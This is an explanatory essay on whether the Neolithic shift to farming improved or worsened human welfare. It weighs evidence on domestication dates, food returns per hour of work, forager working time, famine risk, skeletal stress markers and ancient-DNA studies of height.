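# The Neolithic agricultural transition as progress or as a welfare trap

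## What the first farmers changed, and why the verdict is disputed

The Neolithic (New Stone Age) agricultural transition is the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. It began independently in several parts of the world from about 12,000 years ago, after our species had lived on wild food for nearly 200,000 years. Farming fed many more people on the same land, and cities, writing and states later arose among farmers. But many archaeologists think the first farmers were shorter and sicker and worked harder than the foragers before them, so scholars still disagree about whether the change was progress.

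### Where and when farming began

Agriculture started in more places than scholars once thought. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 regions where people domesticated plants or animals on their own. Most of this happened in two periods. One ran from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago, as the last ice age gave way to the present warm climate, and the other from about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The economist Andrea Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), works with a stricter list of seven. Counts vary partly because archaeologists often cannot tell whether a region invented farming or took the idea from a neighbour. The main cases are:

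- Near East: people had domesticated wheat, barley, sheep and goats by about 11,000 years ago, and pigs and cattle about 1,000 years later, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Origins of World Agriculture*.
- South America: Larson and colleagues put the first evidence of one domesticated squash at about 10,000 years ago. Potatoes and chili peppers also come from this continent.
- Mexico: maize descends from a wild grass, teosinte, which people began to domesticate about 9,000 years ago, as *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* reports.
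- New Guinea: farming in the highlands dates from somewhere between 9,000 and 6,000 years ago in Memorial University's *Vavilov Centers of Origin* (2021). Yams and bananas were among the crops.
- China: two kinds of millet in the north were evolving to suit farmed land by 6,500 years ago, and rice in central China by about 6,000, according to Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*. Memorial University has farming in the Yangtze and Yellow River basins much earlier, at 9,000 years ago.
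- Africa: the oldest evidence, about 6,000 years old, comes from Ethiopia, where people domesticated coffee, teff and finger millet. Farmers in the Sahel, south of the Sahara, domesticated sorghum, pearl millet and African rice.
- Eastern North America: the first domesticated plants date from about 5,000 years ago and a full set of crops from about 3,800, according to *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America*.

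Crops came thousands of years before domestic animals in the Americas, but domestic animals came first in Arabia, India and parts of Africa.

### Settling, cultivating and domesticating

Some of the disagreement over dates, such as the one for China, probably arises because "farming began" can refer to several changes, which often happened centuries or millennia apart.

Foragers live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food. Some practised sedentism, which means living in one place all year. In *Man Makes Himself*, first published in 1936, the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe (1966) warned readers against confusing settled life with cultivation. Hunting and fishing peoples on Canada's Pacific coast had permanent villages of large wooden houses in the nineteenth century, but many cultivators clear a patch of forest, exhaust the soil within a few seasons and move on.

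Cultivation means planting and tending, and people can cultivate plants that are still genetically wild. Domestication is genetic change under human management that makes a plant or animal depend on people. In cereals the usual sign is an ear that stays whole when ripe, whereas the ears of wild wheat break apart and scatter the grain. People who cut the stalks with sickles collect mostly grain from whole ears, and if they sow from that harvest, such plants become a little more common each year without anyone intending it. Larson and colleagues report that this trait took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in wheat, barley and rice. At 25 years to a generation, that is 80 to 160 generations, so no farmer saw more than a small part of the change.

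Societies relied on farming to different degrees, so any line between foragers and farmers is somewhat arbitrary. One dataset that Matranga uses dates each country's transition to the year by which a local population first got at least half its calories from domesticated plants and animals. Gillis and colleagues object that dividing societies into foragers and farmers leaves out the many that managed wild species or combined foraging with farming.

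The order in which people settled and began farming also varied. Matranga finds that people in the Middle East, north China and the Sahel settled down and stored wild food before they farmed. In Mexico and Central America, people did some cultivation before they settled. The order matters for judging welfare because settled life brings crowding and refuse whatever people eat, while a narrow diet comes from depending on a few crops.

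States appeared thousands of years after farming began. Writers often put the gap at about four thousand years, but they do not all measure it between the same points. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), puts at least four millennia between the first domesticated species and anything like a farming village. A review of the book in Inference puts four thousand years between domesticated cereals and the first lasting states. The review's figure works if the count starts when communities came to depend on farming. Steven Mithen, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, dates such communities to about 10,000 years ago, and Scott, in a passage quoted in The Human Journey's *Against the Grain*, dates the first Mesopotamian states to no earlier than about 6,000 years ago. If the count starts with the earliest domestic cereals, which *Let's go fishing*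 dates to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, the gap is at least five thousand years. On either count, people farmed for thousands of years without kings or tax collectors, so the condition of a Bronze Age king's subjects is poor evidence about the first farmers.

### Childe's Neolithic Revolution

Childe gave the transition its best-known name, the "Neolithic Revolution", as a deliberate parallel with the Industrial Revolution. He wanted a test of progress that did not depend on the historian's own loyalties. He reasoned that biologists can count a species as successful if its numbers grow, so historians can judge a change by whether it "helped our species to survive and multiply". Britain's population rose steeply as it industrialized, so the Industrial Revolution passed this test, and Childe thought farming did too.

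Childe argued that the supply of wild game and plants limits foragers' numbers, and that beyond a certain point hunting harder only destroys that supply. Farmers can raise more food by sowing more seed and clearing more land. Their children also add labour, since even small ones can weed or scare birds off a field, whereas a hunter's child is a burden for years. As evidence, Childe noted that European skeletons from the New Stone Age were several hundred times more numerous than those from the whole Old Stone Age, which lasted more than a hundred times as long. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because burial customs changed and older bones survive less well, but few scholars doubt that the population grew.

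Surplus links farming to civilization. Wheat and barley keep well, give a high return and leave the grower free for parts of the year. A community with stored grain can feed people who do not produce food. Childe's example was the bronze axe. Casting bronze is too difficult to do between farm tasks, so a society with bronze axes must have full-time smiths, who eat what others have grown.

Childe deliberately left suffering out of his account. He knew about the child labour and slums of the factory towns, but he argued that nobody could weigh them against earlier conditions, because historians knew so little about how peasants and labourers had lived. He used population figures because they seemed safer. He did not look down on foragers, and described the Ice Age hunters of France as prosperous, with leisure for art. His test shows that farming supported more people, but not how well they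 lived.

### Diamond's "worst mistake"

By the 1980s archaeologists were collecting the kind of comparative evidence that Childe had lacked. Jared Diamond, then a professor at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles, used it to reach the opposite verdict in *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race* (1987), an essay for the popular science magazine *Discover*. He argued against what he called the progressivist view, that people took up farming because it gave them more food for less work.

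Diamond began with living foragers. One group of Kalahari Bushmen spent 12 to 19 hours a week obtaining food, and the Hadza of Tanzania spent 14 hours or less. The Bushmen ate about 75 kinds of wild plant. One study put their daily intake at 2,140 calories and 93 grams of protein, but it covered a month when food was plentiful, which weakens the evidence. A larger problem, which Diamond conceded, is that modern foragers have lived beside farmers for thousands of years and so cannot show what life was like before farming.

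Diamond turned to paleopathology, the study of disease in ancient remains. Skeletons from Greece and Turkey show that near the end of the Ice Age men averaged 5 feet 9 inches and women 5 feet 5 inches. By 3000 BC the averages had fallen to 5 feet 3 inches for men and 5 feet for women. His most detailed case was Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where archaeologists had dug up about 800 skeletons from before and after a switch to intensive maize farming around AD 1150. George Armelagos and colleagues found that the farmers had nearly 50% more of the tooth-enamel defects that point to childhood malnutrition than the earlier people had. Signs of anaemia were four times as common among the farmers, and bone lesions from infection were three times as common. Armelagos estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years before the change to about 19 after it. He and Mark Cohen had also edited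 *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), a collection that Diamond treated as a founding work of the field.

Diamond concluded from this evidence that farming harmed health, and he gave three reasons. Early farmers ate mostly one or a few starchy crops, which provided easy calories but poor nutrition. They risked starvation when a crop failed. They also lived in crowded communities that traded with one another, so parasites and infections could spread. Diamond noted that some archaeologists blamed crowding rather than farming, and replied that crowding and farming encourage each other.

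Diamond also linked farming to inequality. He argued that foragers cannot support kings because they have little stored food for anyone to seize. At Mycenae in Greece, around 1500 BC, royal skeletons were two or three inches taller than those of commoners and had on average one missing or decayed tooth instead of six. Among Chilean mummies from about AD 1000, the elite had bone lesions from disease at a quarter of the rate of commoners. Diamond argued that farming was also worse for women. They bore children more often, which harmed their health, and more women than men among the Chilean mummies had lesions from infection. He also recalled seeing a small woman in New Guinea bent under a bag of rice that he had assigned to four men.

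Some of the evidence is a weak test of what the first farmers changed, because it comes from much later societies. Dickson Mounds records the arrival of intensive maize growing, some four thousand years after people in eastern North America domesticated their first plants, and the Mycenaean royals ruled a Bronze Age kingdom. The claim about stored food is also too general, since some foragers did store it. Lenton and Scheffer (2024) note in *Spread of the cycles* that foragers in places with rich, concentrated wild food could have settlements, trade and social ranks. Diamond's examples make a better case against intensive, crowded and unequal farming societies than against the first sowing of wild cereals.

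The essay ends by explaining why farming spread if it was so bad. Foragers rarely exceeded one person per ten square miles, and farmers averaged a hundred times that. Forager mothers had to space their children about four years apart, because they carried each child until it could keep up with the band. Farming mothers could have a child every two years. Bands that took up farming enjoyed a short period of plenty until their numbers caught up with the food. By then the farmers outnumbered the bands that had refused to farm, and killed them or drove them off the good land. This account fits badly with the word "mistake", because the bands that took up farming could not foresee the result and those that declined lost their territory anyway.

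Scott later extended the case against farming to include the harms of the first states. According to Inference's summary of his account, these states grew up around grain because tax collectors could easily see, measure and store it. Scott argues that they depended heavily on slaves and captives and had to work to keep their own subjects from leaving.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the pessimistic view to a much wider audience with his book *Sapiens*, in which he calls the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud". In NPR's *We Went From Hunter-Gatherers To Space Explorers, But Are We Happier?* (2015), Harari credited the phrase to Diamond, though Diamond's 1987 essay uses "worst mistake". Harari also said that farming made humankind far more powerful but that the individual probably had a worse life.

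### What would make it a trap

To call the transition a welfare trap is to claim that farming made the typical person worse off and that people could not easily abandon it once it had spread. Either claim can be true without the other, but a trap requires both. If farmers were worse off but could return to foraging, farming was a bad bargain that they could undo. An irreversible change that left them better off would not be a trap either.

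Testing the claim about welfare means comparing ordinary people before and after the change, and even good data on diet may not settle it. Matranga gives a reason why people might sensibly accept less food. In his model, a band can move each season to wherever wild food is most plentiful, or settle in one place and store food. Moving provides more food over the year, but storing evens out the supply between seasons, and a meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. (Formally, the band's utility is the sum of the logarithms of its consumption in the two seasons.) Suppose nomads eat 1.8 units in summer and 0.5 in winter, while settlers eat 1 unit in each. The settlers eat 13% less over the year but are better off by the model's measure because they avoid the hungry winter. The model is about settling down, which Matranga treats as the step that led to farming, and it shows that a fall in average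 food intake does not by itself prove a fall in welfare.

Other evidence concerns whether groups went back to foraging, what stopped them, and what happened to those who never farmed. Lenton and Scheffer argue that the change was reversible at first, when people foraged much more than they farmed. Once a population had grown beyond what the surrounding wild land could feed, it could not return to foraging without losing many of its members. On this view, the option of returning disappeared gradually, and at different times in different places.

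Five measures help distinguish the arguments: output (how much food people produced), population, health, working time (the hours people spent getting and preparing food), and autonomy (how far they could decide where to live, what to do and whom to obey). Childe bases his case on output and population. Diamond accepts that both rose but bases his case mainly on health, working time and inequality, which reduces autonomy where an elite can command everyone else. Much of their dispute is therefore about which measure should count, which new excavations cannot settle.

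Writers on AI argue about the transition to farming for two reasons. Some forecasters treat it as an earlier jump in the growth rate of the world economy and ask whether AI could bring another. Others think competition drove the change even though nobody chose the outcome, and they worry that companies and governments competing to build AI are in a similar position.

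## How much food farming produced and how much work it took

Farming produced more food, as Childe argued, but people may still have worked longer to get it, as Diamond thought. Food per hectare limits how many people a region can feed, and food per hour of work affects how much time each person spends getting food. Supply can also vary from year to year, so a family could go hungry when its crop failed even if the average harvest was high.

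Farming can produce more food per hectare but less per hour of work, as an example with invented but realistic numbers shows. A family of four needs about 3 million kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) a year. Suppose that as foragers they range over 10,000 hectares and get 1,500 kcal per hour of work, so they work 2,000 hours a year. As farmers they use 4 hectares and get 1,000 kcal per hour, so they work 3,000 hours. Each hectare now yields 750,000 kcal instead of 300, which is 2,500 times as much, but the family works 50% longer for the same amount of food.

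Scholars have often confused total output with output per hour. The anthropologist Leslie White argued in 1949 that farming greatly increased the energy each person controlled. Marshall Sahlins replied in *The Original Affluent Society* (1972) that farming societies used more energy in total because they had more people, and that an hour of simple farming might yield no more than an hour of foraging.

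### What an hour of work produced

Many early farmers were small and sickly, but the economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that crowding could have caused this even if their methods were productive. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), he therefore directly estimated the food produced per unit of labour, using records of recent people and some archaeological reconstructions.

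He had five estimates for foraging. Three came from the Hadza, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela. The other two came from a reconstruction of prehistoric foraging and a 1917 antelope drive, both in the Great Basin in the western United States. His 15 estimates for farming covered maize, rice, millet and sorghum, and nearly all came from villages in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia where people worked with hand tools.

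Bowles counted storage losses, seed and grinding as well as field work, as his figures for the Mexican village of Tepoztlán show. In 1944 an hour of hoe cultivation there yielded 1.58 kg of maize. Bowles assumed that 10% of a harvest spoiled in storage and that farmers kept 5% of the rest for seed, so 1.58 kg of maize for food took 1.17 hours of field work. Grinding it with stone tools took another 2.73 hours. He treated 79% of the grain as edible, at 3,650 kcal per kilogram, so 3.9 hours of work provided about 4,560 kcal, or 1,167 kcal an hour. Early farmers probably had more land to choose from, so he added 7.9%, which gives 1,260 kcal an hour. Without the deductions for storage, seed and grinding, the return would have been more than 4,500 kcal an hour.

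On average, farming yielded 1,041 kcal per hour of work and foraging yielded 1,662. Bowles then adjusted for two more disadvantages of farming, which are that people wait months for a crop and depend on fewer foods. After these adjustments, farming yielded a little under 60% as much as foraging.

The gap is less certain than these averages suggest. The highest foraging figure, 2,629 kcal for the prehistoric Great Basin, is a simple average of 32 kinds of animals and plants, regardless of how much people ate of each. Without it, the foraging average falls to about 1,420 kcal, still well above the farming average. But five of the 15 farming estimates are higher than the figure of 1,157 kcal for Hadza foragers. None of the farming estimates is for wheat or barley, the first cereals farmed in the Near East.

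Most of the known biases, however, favour farming. Recent farmers had metal blades and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly lived on poor land. The grain harvested per seed sown has risen at least fourfold in the last seven centuries alone. But some of the farmers were short of land, which biases the comparison against farming, and the 7.9% adjustment may not fully correct for that.

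Bowles also made a rough calculation for einkorn, a wheat that people both gathered wild and farmed. He used an experiment in Turkey in which Jack Harlan harvested 2.05 kg of wild einkorn an hour by hand and 2.45 kg with a flint sickle. Farming einkorn yielded 1,147 kcal an hour and gathering it yielded 1,074, but after an allowance for risk and delay, farming yielded 2% to 9% less than gathering. So the two methods were about equal for the same plant, and much of the larger gap probably reflects the other foods that foragers could choose, such as large game.

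Foragers could have had good reason to start planting even if foraging yielded more food per hour on average. If they averaged 1,600 kcal an hour but got only 700 from the poorest seeds they collected, they would have gained by spending that time on a garden that yielded 1,000. Lenton and Scheffer add that foraging returns fall as more people use the same land, while early farmers with plenty of land to clear would have had fairly steady returns.

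This explains small gardens better than full-time farming. As people farm more, they give up the least rewarding wild foods first, so each further hour of farming replaces more rewarding foraging. Bowles concluded that productivity could not explain why farming took over, and suggested population growth and military strength instead.

Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021), in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, found the opposite result on returns. They compared the Hadza with the Tsimane of Bolivia, who hunt and gather but also clear and burn forest to plant crops. Observers recorded what people were doing at sampled moments, about 64,000 times for Hadza adults and 35,500 times for Tsimane adults. A few volunteers in each group wore portable breathing monitors that measured the energy used in tasks such as digging and chopping. The Tsimane obtained roughly 1.5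 to 2 times as much food energy per hour as the Hadza. Tsimane women also used 47% less energy on getting food than Hadza women, who do a lot of hard digging for tubers and other underground plant foods.

Kraft and colleagues collected published figures on 14 foraging societies and 22 small-scale farming societies. The farmers obtained an average of 2,162 kcal of food per hour of work, and the foragers 729. Few of the societies had figures for hourly returns, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

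These farmers did about twice as well as Bowles's farmers, and the foragers did less than half as well as his foragers. Differences in crops and counting probably explain part of this. Bowles included only cereals and counted the time spent grinding or husking every one as work. Kraft and colleagues did not limit their sample to cereals, and they counted processing time only where their sources allowed it. Leaving out grinding can triple a farmer's apparent return, as in the Tepoztlán figures. Kraft and colleagues also accept that people without machetes and other modern tools would have got less from their fields. Bowles's comparison is therefore closer to the situation of people growing barely domesticated cereals with stone tools, and it makes an early gain in food per hour unlikely. Later farmers with better crops and tools may well have done better than foragers.

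### How long people worked

The short working weeks that Diamond quoted for foragers are part of a debate that began in the 1960s. In 1964 the anthropologist Richard Lee spent four weeks with a camp of !Kung, a Bushman people of the Kalahari Desert, and recorded when each person left to find food and when they came back. Adults spent about 2.4 days a week looking for food, or roughly 20 hours. An earlier survey by Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, had found that people spent just under four hours a day on food at one camp and just over five at another.

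Sahlins drew on both studies when he called foragers "the original affluent society". He argued that people can satisfy their wants "either by producing much or desiring little", and that foragers did the latter. They owned little, but on his reading they needed only three to five hours a day to get food and could rest for much of the remaining time.

David Kaplan, in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), collected the objections to this evidence. The Arnhem Land camp with the shortest working hours had nine adults and no children to feed. The researchers had picked the adults up at a mission station and persuaded them to live on wild food, and observed them for only 11 days. By the fifth day, several of the men were so tired of the diet that they walked to a settlement to buy flour and rice. Sahlins also had reservations about this survey, but still concluded from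 it that the people did not work hard.

The larger problem is deciding what counts as work. Lee's first figure left out food preparation, and his later total was about twice as high (kellychang2713, 2022, *original affluent society*). Estimates for the Hadza differ even more.

| People and source | What the count includes | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung, Lee's first count | Getting food | About 20 |
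| !Kung, Lee's fuller count | Getting, processing and cooking food | 44.5 for men, 40.1 for women |
| Hadza, James Woodburn's estimate | Getting food | Under 14 |
| Hadza, Kraft and colleagues | Getting, processing and eating food, making tools, fetching wood and water | About 50 for men, 40 for women |

Totals that include cooking and housework do not show that foragers worked harder than people in industrial countries, whose forty-hour week excludes those tasks. But a fair comparison with early farmers has to count the same tasks for both groups, and the low estimates of foragers' work leave out cooking and housework.

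Free time can also be a sign of hunger. Lee's count of working hours ended on August 1, just before the leanest part of the Kalahari year, when people lived largely on watery, low-calorie roots and bulbs. Kaplan also cites the Mundurucu of Brazil, who had plenty of leisure but went hungry when heavy rain stopped them from hunting. Critics add that working hours don't reflect child deaths, so a short working week is weak evidence of an easy life.

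The best evidence on leisure comes from comparing people within one population, because they share much of their environment and culture. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) studied the Agta, foragers in the northern Philippines who increasingly do farm work. They visited ten camps with 359 people, including 71 men and 71 women. They recorded what everyone was doing four times a day during daylight, for a total of 10,706 observations. They counted childcare and domestic chores separately from leisure, which avoids the main flaw in Lee's first count.

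On average, adults spent 35% of daylight at leisure, 29% working outside the camp, 24% on chores and 12% on childcare. In some camps all the outside work was foraging, while in others up to 80% was farming or other paid or commercial work. Adults had less leisure in camps where non-foraging work made up more of the outside work. The fitted difference across the range of camps is about 15 percentage points of daylight, and Rice Today's *Shift to agriculture results in people working harder and less leisure time* puts it at about 10 hours a week. Women accounted for most of the difference, with leisure about 22 points lower at the non-foraging end of the range, while men's leisure showed no clear change.

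The Agta result supports Diamond, but it is limited evidence about the first farmers. Few Agta own rice fields, and most of those who farm work on other people's land, so some of the lost leisure may come from working for others rather than from farming. The camps also differed in how close they were to farms and how much their members wanted the work, and with only ten camps, these differences could affect the result.

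Comparisons across many societies show little change in working hours when people take up simple farming. In the sample of Kraft and colleagues, foragers worked 4.5 hours a day and small-scale farmers 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Hours ranged from 2.6 to 7.0 for foragers and from 1.8 to 8.5 for farmers. An older compilation by Ross Sackett, which Bowles used as a check, gives 3.7 hours for foragers, 4.2 for people who garden by hand, and 5.5 for farmers who use draft animals and sell part of what they grow. A clear rise in working time may therefore have come with intensive farming, long after people first planted crops.

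### Storage and the risk of a bad harvest

Storage works best against shortages that come every year, such as the hungry winter in Matranga's model. People in what is now Jordan were building grain stores 11,000 to 12,000 years ago, according to KUNC's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013).

Keeping food for several years is harder, because some of it rots and pests or thieves take more. Bowles compared two households that each lose 10% of their stored grain a year. The first eats each harvest within the year and gets 90% of it. The second eats half in the first year and half two years later, after losing 27% of the later half. Its supply is steadier, but it has about 10% less to eat on average. Bowles calculated that the second household would raise slightly fewer surviving children than the first with yields like those of prehistoric maize farmers in Colorado, and the same number with the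 more variable yields of a medieval English estate.

One study used data on 206 Kipsigis women who farmed in Kenya to measure the harm from an uncertain food supply. Women with more land had more children who lived to the age of five, but each extra acre added less than the one before. A shortfall in the harvest therefore does more harm than a surplus of the same size does good. In the study's example, a woman with a steady harvest from 17 acres could expect 7.08 surviving children. If her harvest was equally likely to be that of 29 acres or 5 acres, she could expect 6.80, the same as with a steady harvest from 12 acres.

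A varied diet reduces the risk of food shortages, because different foods seldom fail together. If all foods vary equally and independently, the total supply from nine foods varies a third as much as the supply from one, and the supply from two varies about 71% as much. On this basis, Bowles reduced the value of the farmers' food by 8% and the foragers' by 2%. The reduction for farmers is probably too small, since one drought can ruin both of their crops.

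Farming smooths the food supply when stored food can cover a shortage, or when one field fails and others do not. It makes famine worse when a whole district depends on the same harvest. A forager can eat from a neighbour's kill after a bad week, but after a drought every farming household runs short at once and may stay short until the next harvest. On the English estate in Bowles's data, wheat yields between 1211 and 1349 ranged from about 40% of the average to more than twice the average. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes food crises and famine as lasting threats since the Neolithic.

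Foragers also risked famine. Kaplan quotes research on Australian clans who could not find enough food in years of flood or drought, however hard they worked. They could starve or try to forage on another clan's land.

### How far living foragers resemble early ones

Most of these figures come from people who lived in the last hundred years, who differ from the foragers of 12,000 years ago in ways that bias the comparison in both directions. Farmers and colonists had taken the better land, so Sahlins thought foragers who still managed well in deserts were passing a "supreme test". Bowles had no full figures for foragers on rich coasts and rivers, where many people lived before farming. By this argument, modern data understate how productive ancient foraging was.

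Metal tools and trade have the opposite effect. The Agta sell or exchange about a quarter of their wild food, mostly with farmers. A kilogram of meat gets them about 1.4 kg of rice, which has around 2.5 times as many calories as the meat, so trade with farmers accounts for some of the Agta foragers' leisure. Foragers had no such trade before farming began.

The farming groups are imperfect stand-ins too. Stieglitz (2024), in *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, warns that the Tsimane are not a "premodern" population and differ from ancestral populations in diet, disease, mobility and fertility. Kelly (2013), in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, rejects the idea that foragers fit a single type, so an average over a few surviving groups is a poor guide to any particular ancient one.

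Some modern measurements apply to the past better than others. The time it takes to grind a kilogram of grain between stones, or to cut wild wheat with a flint blade, depends mainly on the plant and the tool. Hours of leisure also depend on markets, land rights and neighbours, which have changed far more. Foraging estimates also depend on the local plants and animals. Some of the first wheat and barley farmers lived near dense wild stands of these cereals, but none of Bowles's five foraging estimates comes from such a place.

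## What skeletons and ancient DNA show about growth and nutrition

Skeletons are the main evidence that farming harmed health. They come from the early foragers and farmers themselves, unlike most of the figures on food returns and working hours. Most of the marks archaeologists study form in childhood, when hunger or illness slows growth, so they are better evidence of children's health than of adults' health.

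### What each mark records

Archaeologists estimate a person's height from the length of the thigh bone or other long bones. Hungry or sick children grow slowly but can catch up if conditions improve, so short adults may have suffered hardship that was severe or lasted for years. Malnutrition and infection are especially harmful when they occur together (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016, *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*). Genes also affect height, and account for about 80% of the variation in many modern populations (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*).

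Enamel defects are grooves or bands of thin enamel that form when illness or hunger interrupts a tooth's growth. Enamel does not renew itself, so the defects last as long as the tooth surface does. Their reported frequency depends heavily on how researchers count them. In one population on the Euphrates around 2000 BC, the frequency averaged 16% across tooth types but was 54% in lower canines, which take longer to form. Shimakura (2025), in *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations*, warns against comparing these tooth-based frequencies with counts of people who have at least one defect.

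Porous lesions are clusters of small holes in the roof of the eye socket (cribra orbitalia) or the vault of the skull (cribra cranii, or porotic hyperostosis if the marrow has also expanded). In the mid-twentieth century, researchers thought that severe anaemia in infancy caused lesions in both places. Researchers now also suspect infections, injuries and various dietary deficiencies (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025, *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*). The lesions seem to form mainly in the first ten years of life.

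Tooth decay mostly reflects diet. Bacteria in the mouth turn sugar and starch into acid, so people who live on starchy crops tend to have more decay even when they have enough to eat. Decay also builds up with age, so a population whose adults live longer will have more of it.

Bones grow thicker where they carry heavy loads, so their strength reflects physical activity. Cox, Ruff and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe*, found that thigh bones became weaker relative to body size when farming arrived in Europe, and weaker again in later periods. They think people were walking less. A weaker thigh bone is therefore not a sign of malnutrition.

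### The 1984 claim and the osteological paradox

The claim that health declined with farming goes back to Cohen and Armelagos's 1984 collection, *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*. Its contributors compared the same kinds of marks in skeletons from before and after populations took up farming, and found that health had worsened in 19 of 21 societies. The result surprised many scholars, who had assumed that farmers multiplied because they were healthier.

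Shimakura cites enamel defect rates in Illinois of 45% for foragers, 60% for people in transition to farming and 80% for farmers. In the Nile valley, the rate rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began.

Most later studies of height also found a decline. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) cites a review that found farmers were shorter in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. The paper also mentions places where height stayed the same or rose.

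In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues argued in *The Osteological Paradox* that skeletons can make a healthier population look sicker. Lesions take time to form, so a child who survives a long illness may carry marks into adulthood that a child who dies within days never develops. The people in a cemetery also differ from those of the same age who lived on, because the frailest are the most likely to die.

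This can mislead. Suppose 100 children are born in each of two villages, and everyone who survives the childhood illness reaches adulthood.

| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Children who fall seriously ill | 60 | 50 |
| Children who die before a lesion forms | 40 | 5 |
| Children who survive with a lesion | 20 | 45 |
| Adults with a lesion | 20 of 60 (33%) | 45 of 95 (47%) |

Village B is healthier, since fewer of its children fall ill and far fewer die. But an archaeologist who compared the adult skeletons would find more lesions in those from village B. Including the children's skeletons would not correct the misleading impression, because 20% of everyone born in village A would have lesions, compared with 45% in village B.

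The paradox means that archaeologists need other evidence to interpret a rise in lesions, such as the age at which people with lesions died. It does not show that early farmers were healthier than foragers. Anderson and colleagues note that in many cemeteries eye-socket lesions are more common in people who died in their twenties and thirties than in those who died later. This suggests that people with lesions died younger, so the lesions were probably not just a sign that people had survived whatever caused them.

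Adult height can be similarly misleading when many children die. If the smallest and weakest die, the surviving adults will be taller on average than the whole group would have been, which can hide poor growth.

### The same lesions in living people

Archaeologists relied on porous lesions for decades without systematic evidence of what the lesions meant in living people. Anderson and colleagues looked for them among the Tsimane, the Bolivian forager-farmers whose food returns Kraft and colleagues had measured. Nearly a quarter of Tsimane die in childhood, and their death rates resemble those of nineteenth-century Europe.

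The researchers examined CT scans of 375 adults aged about 40 and over. They found lesions in the eye sockets of 23 people (6%) and in the skull vault of 46 (12%). The true figures are probably higher, because the scans miss the finest holes in the bone.

The researchers then compared the scans with medical records and blood tests. People with eye-socket lesions had about 31% fewer B cells, which make antibodies, and about half as many naive CD4 T cells, which help the body respond to new infections. They also had a lower ratio of CD4 to CD8 T cells, which can be a sign of long-term strain on the immune system. These results fit the idea that the lesions are marks left by childhood illness with lasting effects. But only 196 people had these cell counts, and only seven of them had eye-socket lesions.

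Vault lesions showed no clear link with any of the health measures. Neither vault nor eye-socket lesions predicted ordinary respiratory infections. The estimated risk of tuberculosis was 2.4 times as high for people with eye-socket lesions, but this estimate came from four cases and had a plausible range of 0.6 to 7.7.

Tsimane people with and without lesions had similar levels of haemoglobin, the protein in blood that carries oxygen, so the lesions are not a sign of anaemia in adults. Childhood anaemia may still have caused them and ended decades before the blood tests. The results weaken Diamond's evidence of anaemia at Dickson Mounds, which came from lesions of this kind.

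Eye-socket lesions were also less common at older ages. The odds of having them fell by about 7% with each year of age, a rate that would halve the odds in roughly ten years. Early deaths among affected people or slow healing could explain this. In either case, the study probably understates the harm because it included no one who had died before 40.

### The dispute over height in Europe

Older studies found a large fall in height when farming began. Marciniak and colleagues cite estimates of about 8 cm for women and 14 cm for men in western Europe, and 11 cm for women and 8 cm for men in the eastern Mediterranean. But most of the first farmers in Europe descended from people who had migrated from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, rather than from local foragers, so the farmers may have been shorter because of their genes, the conditions they grew up in, or both.

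Geneticists try to separate these causes with a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants added together. They first study the DNA and heights of hundreds of thousands of living people to estimate the effect of each variant, which is typically a millimetre or two. They then add up the effects of the variants that an ancient person carried:

score = sum of (effect of each variant × number of copies the person has)

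If a farmer and a forager have the same score but the farmer is shorter, a harder childhood is one possible reason.

Marciniak and colleagues used this method on 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They compared each person's estimated height with the height the score predicted from their DNA. On average, foragers were 1.96 cm taller than predicted and Neolithic people were 1.87 cm shorter, a difference of 3.82 cm before rounding (p = 0.040). Height relative to the prediction gradually recovered through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

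Only 23 of the 167 individuals lived before the Neolithic, so the estimate is imprecise. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 7.5 cm. When the researchers also adjusted for overall genetic ancestry, the difference fell to 2.82 cm (p = 0.12), and its interval included zero. They consider this adjustment too strong because the ancestry measures overlap with the polygenic score, so it partly counts the same genetic effects twice.

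Two studies led by Samantha Cox found less change. In the 2019 study, Cox and colleagues compared DNA from 1,071 ancient people with the skeletons of 1,159, but only 12 people were in both groups. Height predicted from DNA and height estimated from skeletons both stayed level from the Mesolithic (the last foraging period in Europe) to the Neolithic.

Cox, Kaymak-Loveless and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*, studied 659 people from Europe and western Asia for whom they had both DNA and a thigh-bone measurement. Neolithic people were "only modestly shorter" than Mesolithic people, and genes explained at least part of the difference. Rubio Araúna (2025), in the commentary *Human evolution*, goes further and attributes the difference in height mainly to ancestry.

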